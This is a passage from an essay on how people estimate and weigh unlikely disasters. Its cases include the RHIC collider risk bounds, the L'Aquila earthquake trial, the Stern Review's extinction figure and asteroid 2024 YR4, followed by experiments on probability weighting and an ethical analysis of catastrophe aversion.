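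Kent then asked whether anyone would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He was confident that nobody would, and guessed that most people would put the acceptable number below ten. He concluded that Dar's bound was not enough by itself to show that the experiment was safe. Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group, thought it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. He may have been thinking of a single person's risk. A 1 in 50 million chance of death is comparable to an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack, which few people worry about. Kent multiplies that risk by six billion people, and also assumes that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number.

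The 120 is easy to misuse because it comes from an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. The true chance could be zero, and Kent says it is zero if current physics is correct. His argument applies only to people who rely on the bounds alone, as both groups had originally done. Busza's group later relied mainly on the theoretical arguments against strangelets, which Kent deliberately left aside. Anyone who relies on those arguments has to consider how likely the theory is to be wrong, as Ord and his colleagues later did for accelerators with their formula for flawed arguments.

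Kent was also troubled by who had accepted the risk. As far as he could tell, the American government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version of Busza's paper. Brookhaven did not ask for a new authorisation after the revision, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the old text. Physicists and administrators whom the laboratories had chosen to consult had judged what risk was acceptable. Kent wanted society to agree on a risk limit before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and he wanted people with no stake in the experiment to check whether it met that limit.

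Some of those involved at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed a simpler standard, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent puts the asteroid risk at about one in a billion a year. Dar's main bound is equivalent to two in a billion a year, so it narrowly fails, while the most cautious bound from Busza's group fails by a factor of a thousand. Kent rejects the test, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by saying that the deaths were few compared with natural ones.

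RHIC began colliding gold nuclei in 2000 without incident. In 2015 Kent corrected his own error after a reader noticed that he had doubled the highest of the revised bounds.

### The L'Aquila earthquake

The Italian scientists who advised the city of L'Aquila in 2009 never gave a number for the chance of a major earthquake. Small earthquakes had been shaking the area for months, and a local technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was alarming people with earthquake predictions based on radon gas. On March 31, Italy's civil protection department sent its commission on major risks to L'Aquila, where it met for about an hour. According to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi considered a repeat of the city's great earthquake of 1703 unlikely in the short term but said nobody could rule it out.

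The department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, gave the public a more reassuring message in a television interview recorded shortly before the meeting. He said that scientists saw no danger because the small tremors were releasing energy, and he agreed with the interviewer that people could relax over a glass of wine. Seismologists do not accept the claim about energy, and a cluster of small earthquakes makes a large one somewhat more likely. In a police wiretap that emerged later, the head of the department, Guido Bertolaso, described the upcoming meeting as a media operation to calm people down.

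Six days after the meeting, at half past three in the morning, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Many families in L'Aquila traditionally spent the night outdoors after a tremor. Relatives told the court that some of the victims had stayed inside that night because of the official reassurance.

In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and the six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had requested. Scientists around the world protested that Italy was punishing people for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. The prosecutors said they had never expected a prediction, and that the experts' offence was to assess the risk carelessly and misinform the public. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts, who had been more careful than De Bernardinis. It reduced his sentence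 to a suspended two years, in effect holding him responsible for his own reassurance. Italy's highest court upheld the ruling a year later.

Giving residents a number might have helped, although it would have been small. After the disaster, an international commission of seismologists reported that short-term clues such as a swarm of tremors can raise the chance of a large earthquake a hundredfold or more and still leave it below 1 percent on any given day. Suppose the chance in L'Aquila that week was 1 in 1,000, and that a large earthquake would kill 300 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.3, and few mayors would evacuate 70,000 people for that. But a family in an old stone house might still choose to sleep in the car for a few nights, since that would be a minor inconvenience. Telling residents that the chance was "about 1 in 1,000, and higher than usual", rather than that there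 was "no danger", would have let them make that choice.

### Extinction and car crashes

De Bernardinis described an unlikely disaster as no danger. Nearly the opposite happened in 2016, when an assumption in an economic model became the basis for an alarming statistic. On April 29 The Atlantic published an article called "Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely". It quoted a report from the Global Priorities Project, a British research group, which put the average person's risk of dying through human extinction at more than five times their risk of dying on the road.

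Sandman (2016), in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, traces the claim to the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change. Nicholas Stern and his team needed to decide how much weight to give people in the distant future. They reasoned that those people might never exist, and they assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year to allow for this. They had not estimated it from anything. The report's comparison needs only one more number, the American rate of death in car crashes, which is about 1 in 9,395 a year:

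$$\frac{0.001}{1/9{,}395}\approx 9.4.$$

The result is nearly ten, so "more than five times" was a cautious claim, but the calculation used an invented number. A 0.1 percent annual chance of extinction amounts to 9.5 percent over a century. At today's population, it means 8.3 million expected deaths every year.

The report also defined a global catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, while Stern's figure was for the death of everyone. Sandman rightly says this made the claim conservative, since the chance of losing a tenth must be higher than the chance of losing everyone. But the two definitions should not be confused, because they can imply different risks to each person. If the 0.1 percent had referred to events that kill exactly a tenth of humanity, a typical person's yearly chance of dying in one would have been 0.01 percent, about the same as their chance of dying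 in a car crash.

The report's text said that the Stern Review "suggested" a 0.1 percent chance, which was just about accurate. But a large summary quotation called it an "estimate", and The Atlantic based its article on that. A critic on Tumblr then looked up the original. The Global Priorities Project published a correction that conceded the point and linked to the critic, and The Atlantic rewrote its online article. The Atlantic's correction notice gave the figure as a ".01 chance" of extinction per year, which is 1 percent, ten times the figure it was correcting.

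Sandman, a consultant on how to communicate risk, thinks the group did as much as anyone could reasonably expect, and that its main point still holds. The point was that people wear seat belts although they know a fatal crash is unlikely, so they might also take precautions against unlikely global disasters. It does hold, but only if there is some reason to believe that the chance of such a disaster isn't tiny, and the only figure in the comparison turned out to be a placeholder.

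Sandman also claims that better statistics would not have changed many minds. He thinks people find it hard to keep in mind that something is both terrible and very unlikely, so they focus on one and forget the other. Which one they focus on depends mostly on what he calls outrage, meaning how upsetting the situation is apart from how much harm it is likely to do. Risks cause more outrage when they are unfamiliar, when someone else controls them and when people have not agreed to them. In a 1987 article, he compared two hazards. One kills 50 anonymous people around the country every year. The other has one chance in ten of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people at some point in the next decade. The expected number of deaths is 50 a year in both cases, but Sandman says people will probably accept the scattered deaths and will certainly not accept the threat to the neighbourhood.

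By this reasoning human extinction ought to frighten people far more than car crashes do, yet few do anything about it. Sandman suggests several reasons. Some people find the idea unbearable and refuse to think about it. Many can't see what they could do, or don't feel it's their job. Others dislike the proposed remedies more than the danger, like the Americans who said during the Cold War that they would rather be dead than red. He also warns that people who are torn tend to argue with whatever they hear. If a speaker stresses how terrible a disaster would be, they answer that it is unlikely, and vice versa. Sandman draws on forty years of advising companies and campaigners, and offers anecdotes more than experiments. But his account fits the reaction to Hubinger's 10 percent quite well, because other people control the danger Hubinger described and hardly anyone has agreed to it.

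### Asteroid 2024 YR4

People can watch the estimated chance of an asteroid impact change from day to day as evidence comes in. In December 2024, astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across. By late January 2025 they gave it more than a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth on December 22, 2032. This led the International Asteroid Warning Network to issue its first threat notice, according to the European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. On February 18 the chance reached 3.1 percent, or 1 in 32, the highest ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, but within a week it had fallen to practically zero.

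Newspaper readers saw the danger grow for three weeks and then vanish. Estimates of impact risk normally behave this way, though the change could easily look like a false alarm or a mistake. A few weeks of observations don't fix an orbit exactly, so astronomers can only calculate a long, narrow window through which the asteroid will pass on the day of the possible impact. If the Earth lies inside the window, and every part of the window is about equally likely, the chance of an impact is the width of the Earth divided by the length of the window. New observations shorten the window. The chance rises while the Earth is still inside, because the Earth takes up a larger share of the window, and drops to zero once the Earth falls outside.

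The table follows 1,000 imaginary asteroids that all start with a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth.

| Length of the window, in Earth widths | Asteroids with the Earth still inside | Chance of impact for each | Expected impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 32 | 320 | 3.1% | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 10 |

The last column never changes, so the astronomers are not exaggerating at any stage. Of the 320 asteroids that reach 3.1 percent, 310 will miss. The rise from 1 to 3.1 percent is also not evidence that the chance will keep rising, because the current figure already allows for both a further rise and a fall.

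The estimated chance of the asteroid hitting the Moon rose and then fell too. After astronomers had ruled out a collision with the Earth, the asteroid's possible paths still included one with the Moon, and by the time it had faded from view the chance of a lunar impact had risen to 4.3 percent, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*. Astronomers observed it again with the James Webb Space Telescope on February 18 and 26, 2026. On March 5, NASA announced that these observations had ruled out a lunar impact, as quoted by EarthSky. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports that the observations reduced the uncertainty in the asteroid's position from 0.7 to 0.05 arcseconds. It will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon, and the team found no possible collision with the Earth in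 the next 100 years.

The peak estimate of 3.1 percent was the chance of an impact anywhere along a path that crossed a good deal of ocean. An asteroid of this size could devastate a city but not threaten humanity. There is no reason to expect estimates of extinction from AI to change in the same way, because astronomers agree on how to calculate the window and on which observations will shorten it. No comparable measurement had taken place when the median answer of AI researchers went from 5 to 10 percent.

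### What case reports can and cannot show

Case reports are good evidence of how people produce numbers and what happens to those numbers afterwards, because readers can compare Busza's first version with his second, or the Stern Review with the article in The Atlantic. But these cases became famous for a scandal, a death toll or a good story, so they are poor evidence of how often such things happen. People rarely write about the many times an expert called a disaster unlikely, a journalist reported it correctly and nothing happened.

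These cases also rarely show whether the probability was right. The shuttle is an exception because it flew 135 times, and asteroids are another because astronomers can check their methods against thousands of them. The earthquake in L'Aquila does not prove that "unlikely" was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The planet's survival after RHIC does not settle the dispute over the bounds, since survival was the expected outcome under both the bounds and Kent's criticism.

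Experts can disagree widely even when they have a physical record to work from. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, an article by a data scientist, compares two estimates of the chance that an asteroid causes human extinction in the next century. Jean-Marc Salotti used the history of impacts on the Moon to estimate 1 in 300 million, while Toby Ord gave 1 in a million. At today's population, those estimates equal 28 and 8,300 expected deaths. Ord's total for all existential catastrophes, 1 in 6, is based on even less of a record. The article suggests that such a figure may matter mainly for its psychological effect, since 1 in 100 might feel small enough to ignore and 1 in 3 might sound irrational.

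## Experiments on how people weigh unlikely disasters

Someone can accept that extinction has a 5 percent chance and still act as though the chance were larger or smaller. Psychologists and economists have measured for decades how much weight people give small probabilities when making choices, mostly in experiments with students and small sums of money. In some experiments people act as if an unlikely loss were more probable than it is, and in others as if it couldn't happen.

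### Probability weighting

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people actually choose between risky options. Before multiplying, it replaces each loss with a value that grows more slowly than the loss itself, and each probability with a decision weight, which researchers infer from people's choices. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) used this formula for the weight of a loss with probability *p*:

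$$w(p)=\frac{p^{g}}{\left(p^{g}+(1-p)^{g}\right)^{1/g}}$$

If *g* were 1, the weight would equal the probability. Their median estimate of *g* for losses was 0.69, which gives these weights:

| Probability of the loss | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 77% |
| 95% | 85% |

A 5 percent chance therefore counts as about 11 percent. The weights change fastest near 0 and 100 percent. Cutting a risk from 5 percent to zero removes 11 points of weight, while cutting it from 10 to 5 percent removes only 6, although both cuts save the same expected number of lives.

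The estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each received $25 for three one-hour sessions, whatever they chose. A computer showed them a gamble, such as a 5 percent chance of losing $100, beside a list of sure losses, and then a finer list to find the sure loss that seemed equally bad. For that gamble the median answer was $8, compared with an expected loss of $5. It was less than $11 because large losses felt a little less bad than their size would suggest. In the fitted model, the badness of a loss grows as its size to the power 0.88. The equivalent sure loss is then

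$$0.111^{1/0.88}\times \$100\approx \$8.$$

None of these gambles involved more than $400, and nobody lost real money. Tversky and Kahneman defended the flat fee by citing experiments in which real payments made little difference. In one of them, Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata let students in Beijing earn about three times their normal monthly income in a single session. On average, the students still valued a 5 percent chance of a prize at three times its expected value. This is good evidence that people overweight small probabilities even when the stakes are high, at least for prizes.

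The formula is less reliable for smaller probabilities. The median student considered a 1 percent chance of losing $200 equivalent to a certain loss of one and a half times the expected loss, but for a 1 percent chance of losing $400 the ratio was three and a half. Tversky and Kahneman claimed a reasonably good fit only between 5 and 95 percent, and warned that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether. A 5 percent chance of extinction is at the edge of that range, and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is well below it. The formula would give a one-in-a-million chance a weight about 72 times its probability, but the students never saw a probability anywhere near that low.

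When the loss was unlikely, three of the 25 people usually preferred the gamble to a sure loss of the same expected size, which is the opposite of what the formula predicts.

### Learning from experience

People who learn the odds from experience tend to give rare events too little weight. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) divided 100 students at the Technion in Haifa into two groups. One group read descriptions of the options. The other saw two unlabelled buttons and could click them as often as they liked to see sample results. They then made a single choice that counted for money.

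In one problem, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Each point was worth two cents, so the most they could lose was 64 cents. Of those who read the odds, 64 percent chose the sure loss, compared with 28 percent of those who had sampled the buttons.

Small samples explain much of the difference. The median student clicked only about 15 times per problem, split between the two buttons. Someone who clicks the risky button seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing a loss that occurs one time in ten. In this problem, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than its true frequency took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who had seen it at least that often. Students also gave more weight to recent results, which are unlikely to include a rare event. The second half of a student's clicks correctly predicted 75 percent of final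 choices, and the first half only 59 percent.

Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected in 2006 that this might be sampling error. A student who never saw the loss had misleading information and may have weighed that information correctly. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error is only part of the explanation. The dispute matters for theories of choice, but nobody has an accurate sample for human extinction anyway, because no one alive has seen it happen.

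Most people learn about the risk from a description, such as Hubinger's 10 percent, and then go on living without a catastrophe. In a similar experimental task, people choose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. They prefer the sure loss at first, but switch to the gamble after fewer than five rounds with feedback. Five rounds give almost no evidence about a 5 percent risk, since 77 percent of the time the loss doesn't occur in any of them. Several years without a catastrophe could reassure people in the same way after a frightening forecast, although survival is very weak evidence that the forecast was too high.

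### Insurance against unlikely losses

Overweighting and neglect can also appear in the same experiment. In *Insurance for low-probability hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) asked people to bid real money for insurance against losing $4, with the chance of the loss ranging from 1 to 90 percent. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1 percent, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 cents. When the researchers raised the loss to $40 and kept the chance at 1 percent, the same split appeared and lasted through 50 rounds.

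An average is misleading when people divide like this. If half of a group bid nothing to avoid an expected loss of 40 cents and the other half bid 80 cents, the average bid is exactly 40 cents, even though nobody bid that amount. Similarly, the public might seem on average to take a 5 percent chance of extinction at face value when hardly anyone does.

People may have bid zero because they don't think about risks below some threshold of probability. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) describes laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones, and suggests such a threshold as one possible reason. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) argue in *Neglecting Disaster* that ignoring a rare event can be sensible, because finding out its true probability may not be worth the time and effort, even when insurance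 is cheap.

But people don't always ignore unlikely losses. In a later experiment designed to remove possible flaws in the earlier ones, people bought more insurance against less likely losses when the expected loss and the insurer's mark-up stayed the same. So something besides probability must help determine who ignores a risk.

Worry is the best candidate for explaining why some people ignore unlikely disasters while others pay far too much for insurance against them. *Low-probability insurance decisions* (Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas, 2002) reports an experiment in which this difference was explained by how concerned people were, not by their estimates of the probability. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) describes an experiment with large sums at stake and very small probabilities of loss. Many people again offered nothing for protection,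 while many others offered surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were ambiguous, meaning not known exactly, fewer people offered nothing and the rest offered more. Worry influenced those offers much more than people's own estimates of the probability did, and making the ambiguous probability 1,000 times as high had almost no effect.

For a threat to everyone alive, a thousandfold increase in probability could mean a rise from 0.005 percent to 5 percent, which would raise expected deaths from 415,000 to 415 million. Forecasts of extinction are also extremely ambiguous. If people treated them like the losses in that experiment, experts would change few minds by arguing over the right percentage, and it would matter much more whether their audience was worried at all.

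These results fit a two-step account. First, personal experience, worry and the effort of finding out more determine whether someone pays attention to an unlikely disaster. Second, people who pay attention usually give the probability too much weight, while the rest act as if it were zero. No single experiment establishes this account, but it explains why people can overweight a small probability when the odds are described to them, even though many never buy insurance.

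### Strong feelings and probability neglect

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for a different mistake. In his sense, people are so frightened of an outcome that they ignore how unlikely it is, and they overreact. (The term is confusing because *Determinants of Probability Neglect and Risk Attitudes for Disaster Risk*, a study of flood insurance, uses it for people who treat the probability as zero.)

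Much of the argument for Sunstein's version relies on experiments in Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). In one of them, people said how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical experiment that carried either a 1 percent or a 99 percent chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median was $7 for the 1 percent chance and $10 for the 99 percent chance, according to Sunstein and Zeckhauser's *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (2010). When the threat was a $20 penalty instead, people offered 18 times as much to avoid the higher chance as to avoid the lower one.

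In another of the experiments, people preferred cash to a kiss from their favourite film star when both prizes were certain, but preferred the kiss when both were unlikely. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate this result in *Many Labs 2*, a project that retested 28 psychological findings in dozens of laboratories around the world. The result did not replicate. According to FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a database of replications, the difference was tiny and in the opposite direction. The Center for Open Science's *28 classic and contemporary psychology findings replicated* notes that findings which failed in the project did so in almost all the samples, so an unusual group of participants is unlikely to be the reason.

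This replication concerned attractive prizes, so it does not directly refute the result about shocks. But *A shocking experiment* (2007) gave people choices between lotteries with real electric shocks and fitted their choices with the formula that Tversky and Kahneman had used. The results were similar to those for losing money. Besides facing real shocks, these people made a long series of choices, so they could see the probabilities change. People who answer a single question have no other probability to compare theirs with. Still, it is hard to believe that fear always makes people ignore probability if it didn't do so for people facing real pain.

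Even when people do respond weakly to probability, feelings may not be the reason. *Valuing Money and Things* argues that money is unusually easy to multiply by a probability because it is already a number, while most other outcomes are not. A person can easily work out 1 percent of $20, but 1 percent of an electric shock has no obvious value. If this is right, describing extinction as 8.3 billion deaths should make people more sensitive to its probability than describing it as the end of everything, even if both descriptions are equally frightening.

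Sunstein and Zeckhauser also tested the idea by asking law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. Half the students read a gruesome description of the cancer.

| Harvard students' answers | Mean for 1 in 100,000 | Mean for 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description | $241 | $59 |
| Gruesome description | $250 | $211 |

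Students who read the plain description valued avoiding a risk ten times as large about four times as much, although the change in risk would justify a tenfold difference. Those who read the gruesome description valued avoiding the larger risk hardly more than the smaller one. The groups were very small, some with fewer than 20 students, so this is only suggestive evidence about the effect of emotion.

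Outrage seems to work like fear. Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe a 1998 experiment by Peter Sandman, Neil Weinstein and William Hallman, who compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste and from radon, a gas that seeps naturally into basements. People found the nuclear waste much more threatening and were more willing to act against it, even when the risk and its consequences were identical. Outrage affected people's reactions almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did.

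### Numbers of deaths

An expected-loss calculation also requires people to care in proportion to the number of deaths. David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested this in 1997. In one study, they asked how many lives a medical institute would need to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Nearly two-thirds of participants set a higher minimum for the larger group, as though each life in it were worth less. In another study, participants thought it more worthwhile to save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than in a camp of 250,000.

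The researchers called this psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the senses. A candle visibly brightens a dark room but hardly changes a bright one. The effect may not be general. In 2021, Ignazio Ziano and colleagues revisited the experiments and asked whether large numbers numb people or sometimes make them more sensitive.

Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, suggest that such effects depend on whether people value something by feeling or by calculation. When people calculate, each additional unit adds about the same value. When they go by feeling, the number matters much less, because a picture of one endangered panda is about as moving as a picture of four. By this reasoning, someone may feel about the same whether they imagine four million deaths, 415 million or 8.3 billion.

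Numbing and probability weighting push the comparison between the gamble and the sure loss in opposite directions. Suppose people give a 5 percent chance a weight of 11 percent, and their concern grows as the number of deaths to some power. The sure loss that seems as bad as a 5 percent chance of extinction then depends on the power:

| Power | Effect of doubling the deaths on concern | Equivalent sure loss |
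|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as much | 925 million deaths |
| 0.88 (the value for money) | 1.84 times | 686 million |
| 0.73 | 1.66 times | 411 million |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 103 million |

At a power of about 0.73, the two distortions almost cancel, and people would roughly agree that a 5 percent chance of extinction is as bad as a certain loss of 5 percent of people, without calculating the expected loss. With stronger numbing, they would think the chance of extinction much less bad than the certain death of 415 million.

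No laboratory task reproduces a judgement about extinction, so the table does not predict what anyone would choose. In the money experiments, somebody knew the true odds, and the losses were small and survivable. None of this is true of extinction. The studies of numbing also varied the share of a group that would be saved, which mattered a great deal to participants. Extinction kills the whole group, so people might find it far worse than a smooth curve suggests, even if they barely distinguish 415 million deaths from a billion. Experiments that ask people to choose directly between deaths come closer to such a judgement, although those choices are hypothetical too.

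### Experts and lay people

Experts' judgements of risk may follow death tolls more closely than lay people's do. In the late 1970s, Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups of Americans to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from smoking and handguns to food colouring. One group was 15 people who worked on risk professionally. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the number of Americans each hazard killed in a year, compared with about 0.5 to 0.6 for the lay groups. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30, while the experts ranked it twentieth.

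Lay people estimated that nuclear power killed very few people in a typical year, but many of them could imagine a disastrous year with more than 10,000 deaths. Slovic later linked lay people's ratings of risk to dread, a combination of qualities such as lack of control, involuntary exposure and the potential for catastrophe.

Annual deaths are a poor guide to the risk of extinction because the toll is zero in every year until the last. An expert who ranked risks by past deaths would put extinction below bee stings. An expert who used expected deaths instead would count a 5 percent chance of extinction by 2100 as about 5.6 million deaths a year, more than four times the number killed on the world's roads. Lay people's attention to possible catastrophes can look irrational when compared with annual deaths, but it at least keeps them from judging extinction by past deaths alone.

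In 2001, Gene Rowe and George Wright examined nine studies comparing how experts and the public judge risk, and found little evidence that experts judged it differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In later studies, the experts also differed from the public in social and demographic characteristics associated with lower risk ratings, so expertise might not have caused the difference in ratings. Nobody in the original group of 15 experts could have been an expert on all 30 hazards, which were as different as surgery and pesticides. Their ratings may have correlated highly with annual deaths only because they took "risk" to mean annual deaths.

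Professional experience doesn't seem to prevent probability weighting either. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study in which experienced oil executives, choosing between large but hypothetical sums, showed the same general pattern as students, including aversion to unlikely losses. The executives made risky decisions for a living and could often see the results. AI researchers never get that feedback about extinction, so there is little reason to assume that those who answer 5 percent would weight the risk at exactly 5 percent in their own decisions.

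## The expected-loss argument when only people alive today are counted

Experiments on choice can't settle how much a 5 percent chance of extinction *ought* to count. Someone who learns that they treat 5 percent as if it were 11 may decide to correct for it, as they would correct for a watch that runs fast. The expected-loss equivalence follows from three premises:

1. How bad an outcome is depends only on how many people die in it.
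2. Each death adds the same amount of badness, whether it is the first or the last.
3. To find how bad a risky prospect is, one multiplies the badness of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

Together these imply that a 5 percent chance of killing all 8.3 billion people is exactly as bad as the certain death of 415 million. Premise 1 already leaves out a good deal, including future generations, the ages of the victims and the grief of survivors. (The death of 415 million people would put billions in mourning, while extinction would leave nobody to mourn.)

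### Equal risks for everyone

The best reason to accept the equivalence does not depend on these premises. If a lottery picks the 415 million victims, each person has a 5 percent chance of dying in either case, so nobody who cares only about staying alive has a reason to prefer one to the other. If the extinction gamble is still worse than the lottery, it is hard to name anyone for whom it is worse.

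Economists call the idea behind this the ex ante Pareto principle. In its usual form, it requires a government to choose a policy that gives every person better prospects than the alternatives do. The lottery argument uses a related principle, that two policies are equally good if each person's prospects are equally good under both.

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a planner who maximises expected value and also respects each individual's expected utility must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities, as Marc Fleurbaey explains in *Assessing risky social situations* (2009). If every life gets the same weight and only survival matters, the ranking depends only on the number of deaths. Anyone who thinks the last billion deaths are worse than the first billion must therefore give up either premise 3 or the ex ante Pareto principle.

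The lottery argument covers only people's interest in their own survival, but most people also care who else survives. Under the extinction risk, a family of four has a 95 percent chance that all of them live and a 5 percent chance that all of them die. Under the lottery, the chance that all four live is only about 81 percent, but the chance that all four die is about 1 in 160,000. Parents who dread outliving a child should prefer the extinction risk, while those who above all want somebody in the family to survive should prefer the lottery.

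The argument also assumes that everyone is equally likely to be among the 5 percent who die. The risk of dying in a famine or war depends on where people live and how poor they are, so a disaster that killed 5 percent of humanity would probably expose some people to far more than a 5 percent risk and others to almost none. People in safe countries would then have a selfish reason to prefer the certain loss.

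### When later deaths count for more

One way to test premise 2 is to suppose that the badness of *N* deaths is *N* to the power *a*. If *a* is 1, every death counts the same. If *a* is greater than 1, each further death adds more than the one before. With *N* as the whole population, the badness of the gamble divided by the badness of the certain loss is

$$\frac{0.05\,N^{a}}{(0.05\,N)^{a}}=20^{\,a-1}.$$

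| *a* | Effect of doubling the deaths | Badness of the gamble compared with the certain loss | Certain loss as bad as the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.7 times as bad | 0.55 times | 196 million deaths |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 415 million |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times | 1.8 times | 684 million |
| 2 | 4 times | 20 times | 1.86 billion |

A small change in the power is therefore enough to break the equivalence. Raising it from 1 to 1.2 makes the gamble nearly twice as bad as the certain loss. Adrian Kent's argument about particle accelerators works for any power of 1 or more, because he assumed only that the gamble is *at least* as bad as the certain loss.

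As the last column shows, a planner who sets *a* as high as 2 has to regard the certain death of 1.86 billion people as no worse than the 5 percent chance of extinction. If a lottery picked the victims, each person's chance of dying would be 22 percent instead of 5 percent. The planner would find it hard to justify that higher risk to any of them.

The power also gives individual deaths strangely unequal weights. When *a* is 1.2, the last death in an extinction counts about 116 times as much as a single death on its own. When *a* is 2, it counts as much as 16.6 billion single deaths, which is twice the number of people alive.

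Raising the number of deaths to a power above 1 also causes a problem for smaller disasters, because someone has to decide which deaths to count together. The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, compares a train accident at Kaprun in Austria, which killed 155 people and which the regional governor called a catastrophe, with the 552 deaths on Austrian roads in a single year, which few people would call one. With a power of 1.2, the train accident is 2.7 times as bad as 155 accidents that kill one person each. Stefánsson then imagines a higher speed limit that causes 155 extra road deaths over four months. These deaths are as bad as the train accident if they count as one outcome because they result from one decision, but much less bad if each crash counts separately, even though the victims are the same. The problem disappears when *a* is 1, because grouping the deaths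 differently then doesn't change the total.

People who think mass deaths are disproportionately bad are often thinking of what those deaths would cause. Losing 415 million people might wreck food supplies and governments, and Stefánsson points out that a loss is often a catastrophe because it destabilises society. But if the collapse kills more people, they should already be included in the number of deaths, so a power above 1 would count them twice.

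It seems more natural to keep *a* at 1 and add a separate loss that occurs only if everyone dies. If that loss were as bad as another 8.3 billion deaths, the gamble would be as bad as the certain death of 830 million people, and the judgement about train accidents would stay the same. Part of this loss could fall on people alive today, many of whom want their children, languages and cities to outlast them, but most of it would presumably concern people who would never be born.

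### The conflict between equal risks and avoiding catastrophe

In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that catastrophe aversion conflicts with risk equity, the preference for spreading a given total risk evenly. Stefánsson illustrates Keeney's definition with a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths, which is "more catastrophic" than one certain death although the expected number of deaths is the same. Someone who is catastrophe averse prefers the certain death.

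Two people are enough to show why. Let their independent risks of death be *p*₁ and *p*₂, and let *U*₀, *U*₁ and *U*₂ be the values a planner gives to no deaths, one death and two deaths. The expected value is

$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\,U_0+(p_1+p_2-2p_1p_2)\,U_1+p_1p_2\,U_2.$$

If *s* stands for the total risk, *p*₁ + *p*₂, this is the same as

$$(1-s)\,U_0+s\,U_1+p_1p_2\,(U_0-2U_1+U_2).$$

If the total *s* is fixed, only *p*₁*p*₂, the chance that both people die, can vary. It is greatest when the two risks are equal. For example, if the total risk is 1, *p*₁*p*₂ is zero when one person is certain to die and the other is safe, and a quarter when each has a 50 percent chance of dying.

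A planner who prefers equal risks therefore wants *p*₁*p*₂ to be large, so the bracket must be positive. This means that *U*₀ + *U*₂ is greater than 2*U*₁, so the planner must also prefer a coin toss between no deaths and two deaths to one certain death. A catastrophe-averse planner has a negative bracket and must prefer to concentrate the whole danger on one person. If the badness of *n* deaths is *n*<sup>*a*</sup>, the bracket equals 2 − 2<sup>*a*</sup>, which is positive when *a* is below 1 and negative when *a* is above 1. When *a* is exactly 1, the planner cares about neither equality nor catastrophe and only minimises expected deaths.

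The result assumes that the risks are independent, which they are not in an extinction. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, show that the same formula holds for linked risks if *p*₁*p*₂ is replaced by the actual chance that both people die, which can be higher or lower. In one of their examples, two people start with risks of 50 and 25 percent and a 12.5 percent chance that both die. If the risks are evened out to 37.5 percent each, the chance that both die can be anywhere from zero to 37.5 percent, depending on how the risks are linked.

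Four ways of causing one expected death among two people make the difference clear:

| Prospect | Each person's risk | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named person dies | 100% and 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A coin toss picks one victim | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Independent risks | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Both live or both die | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

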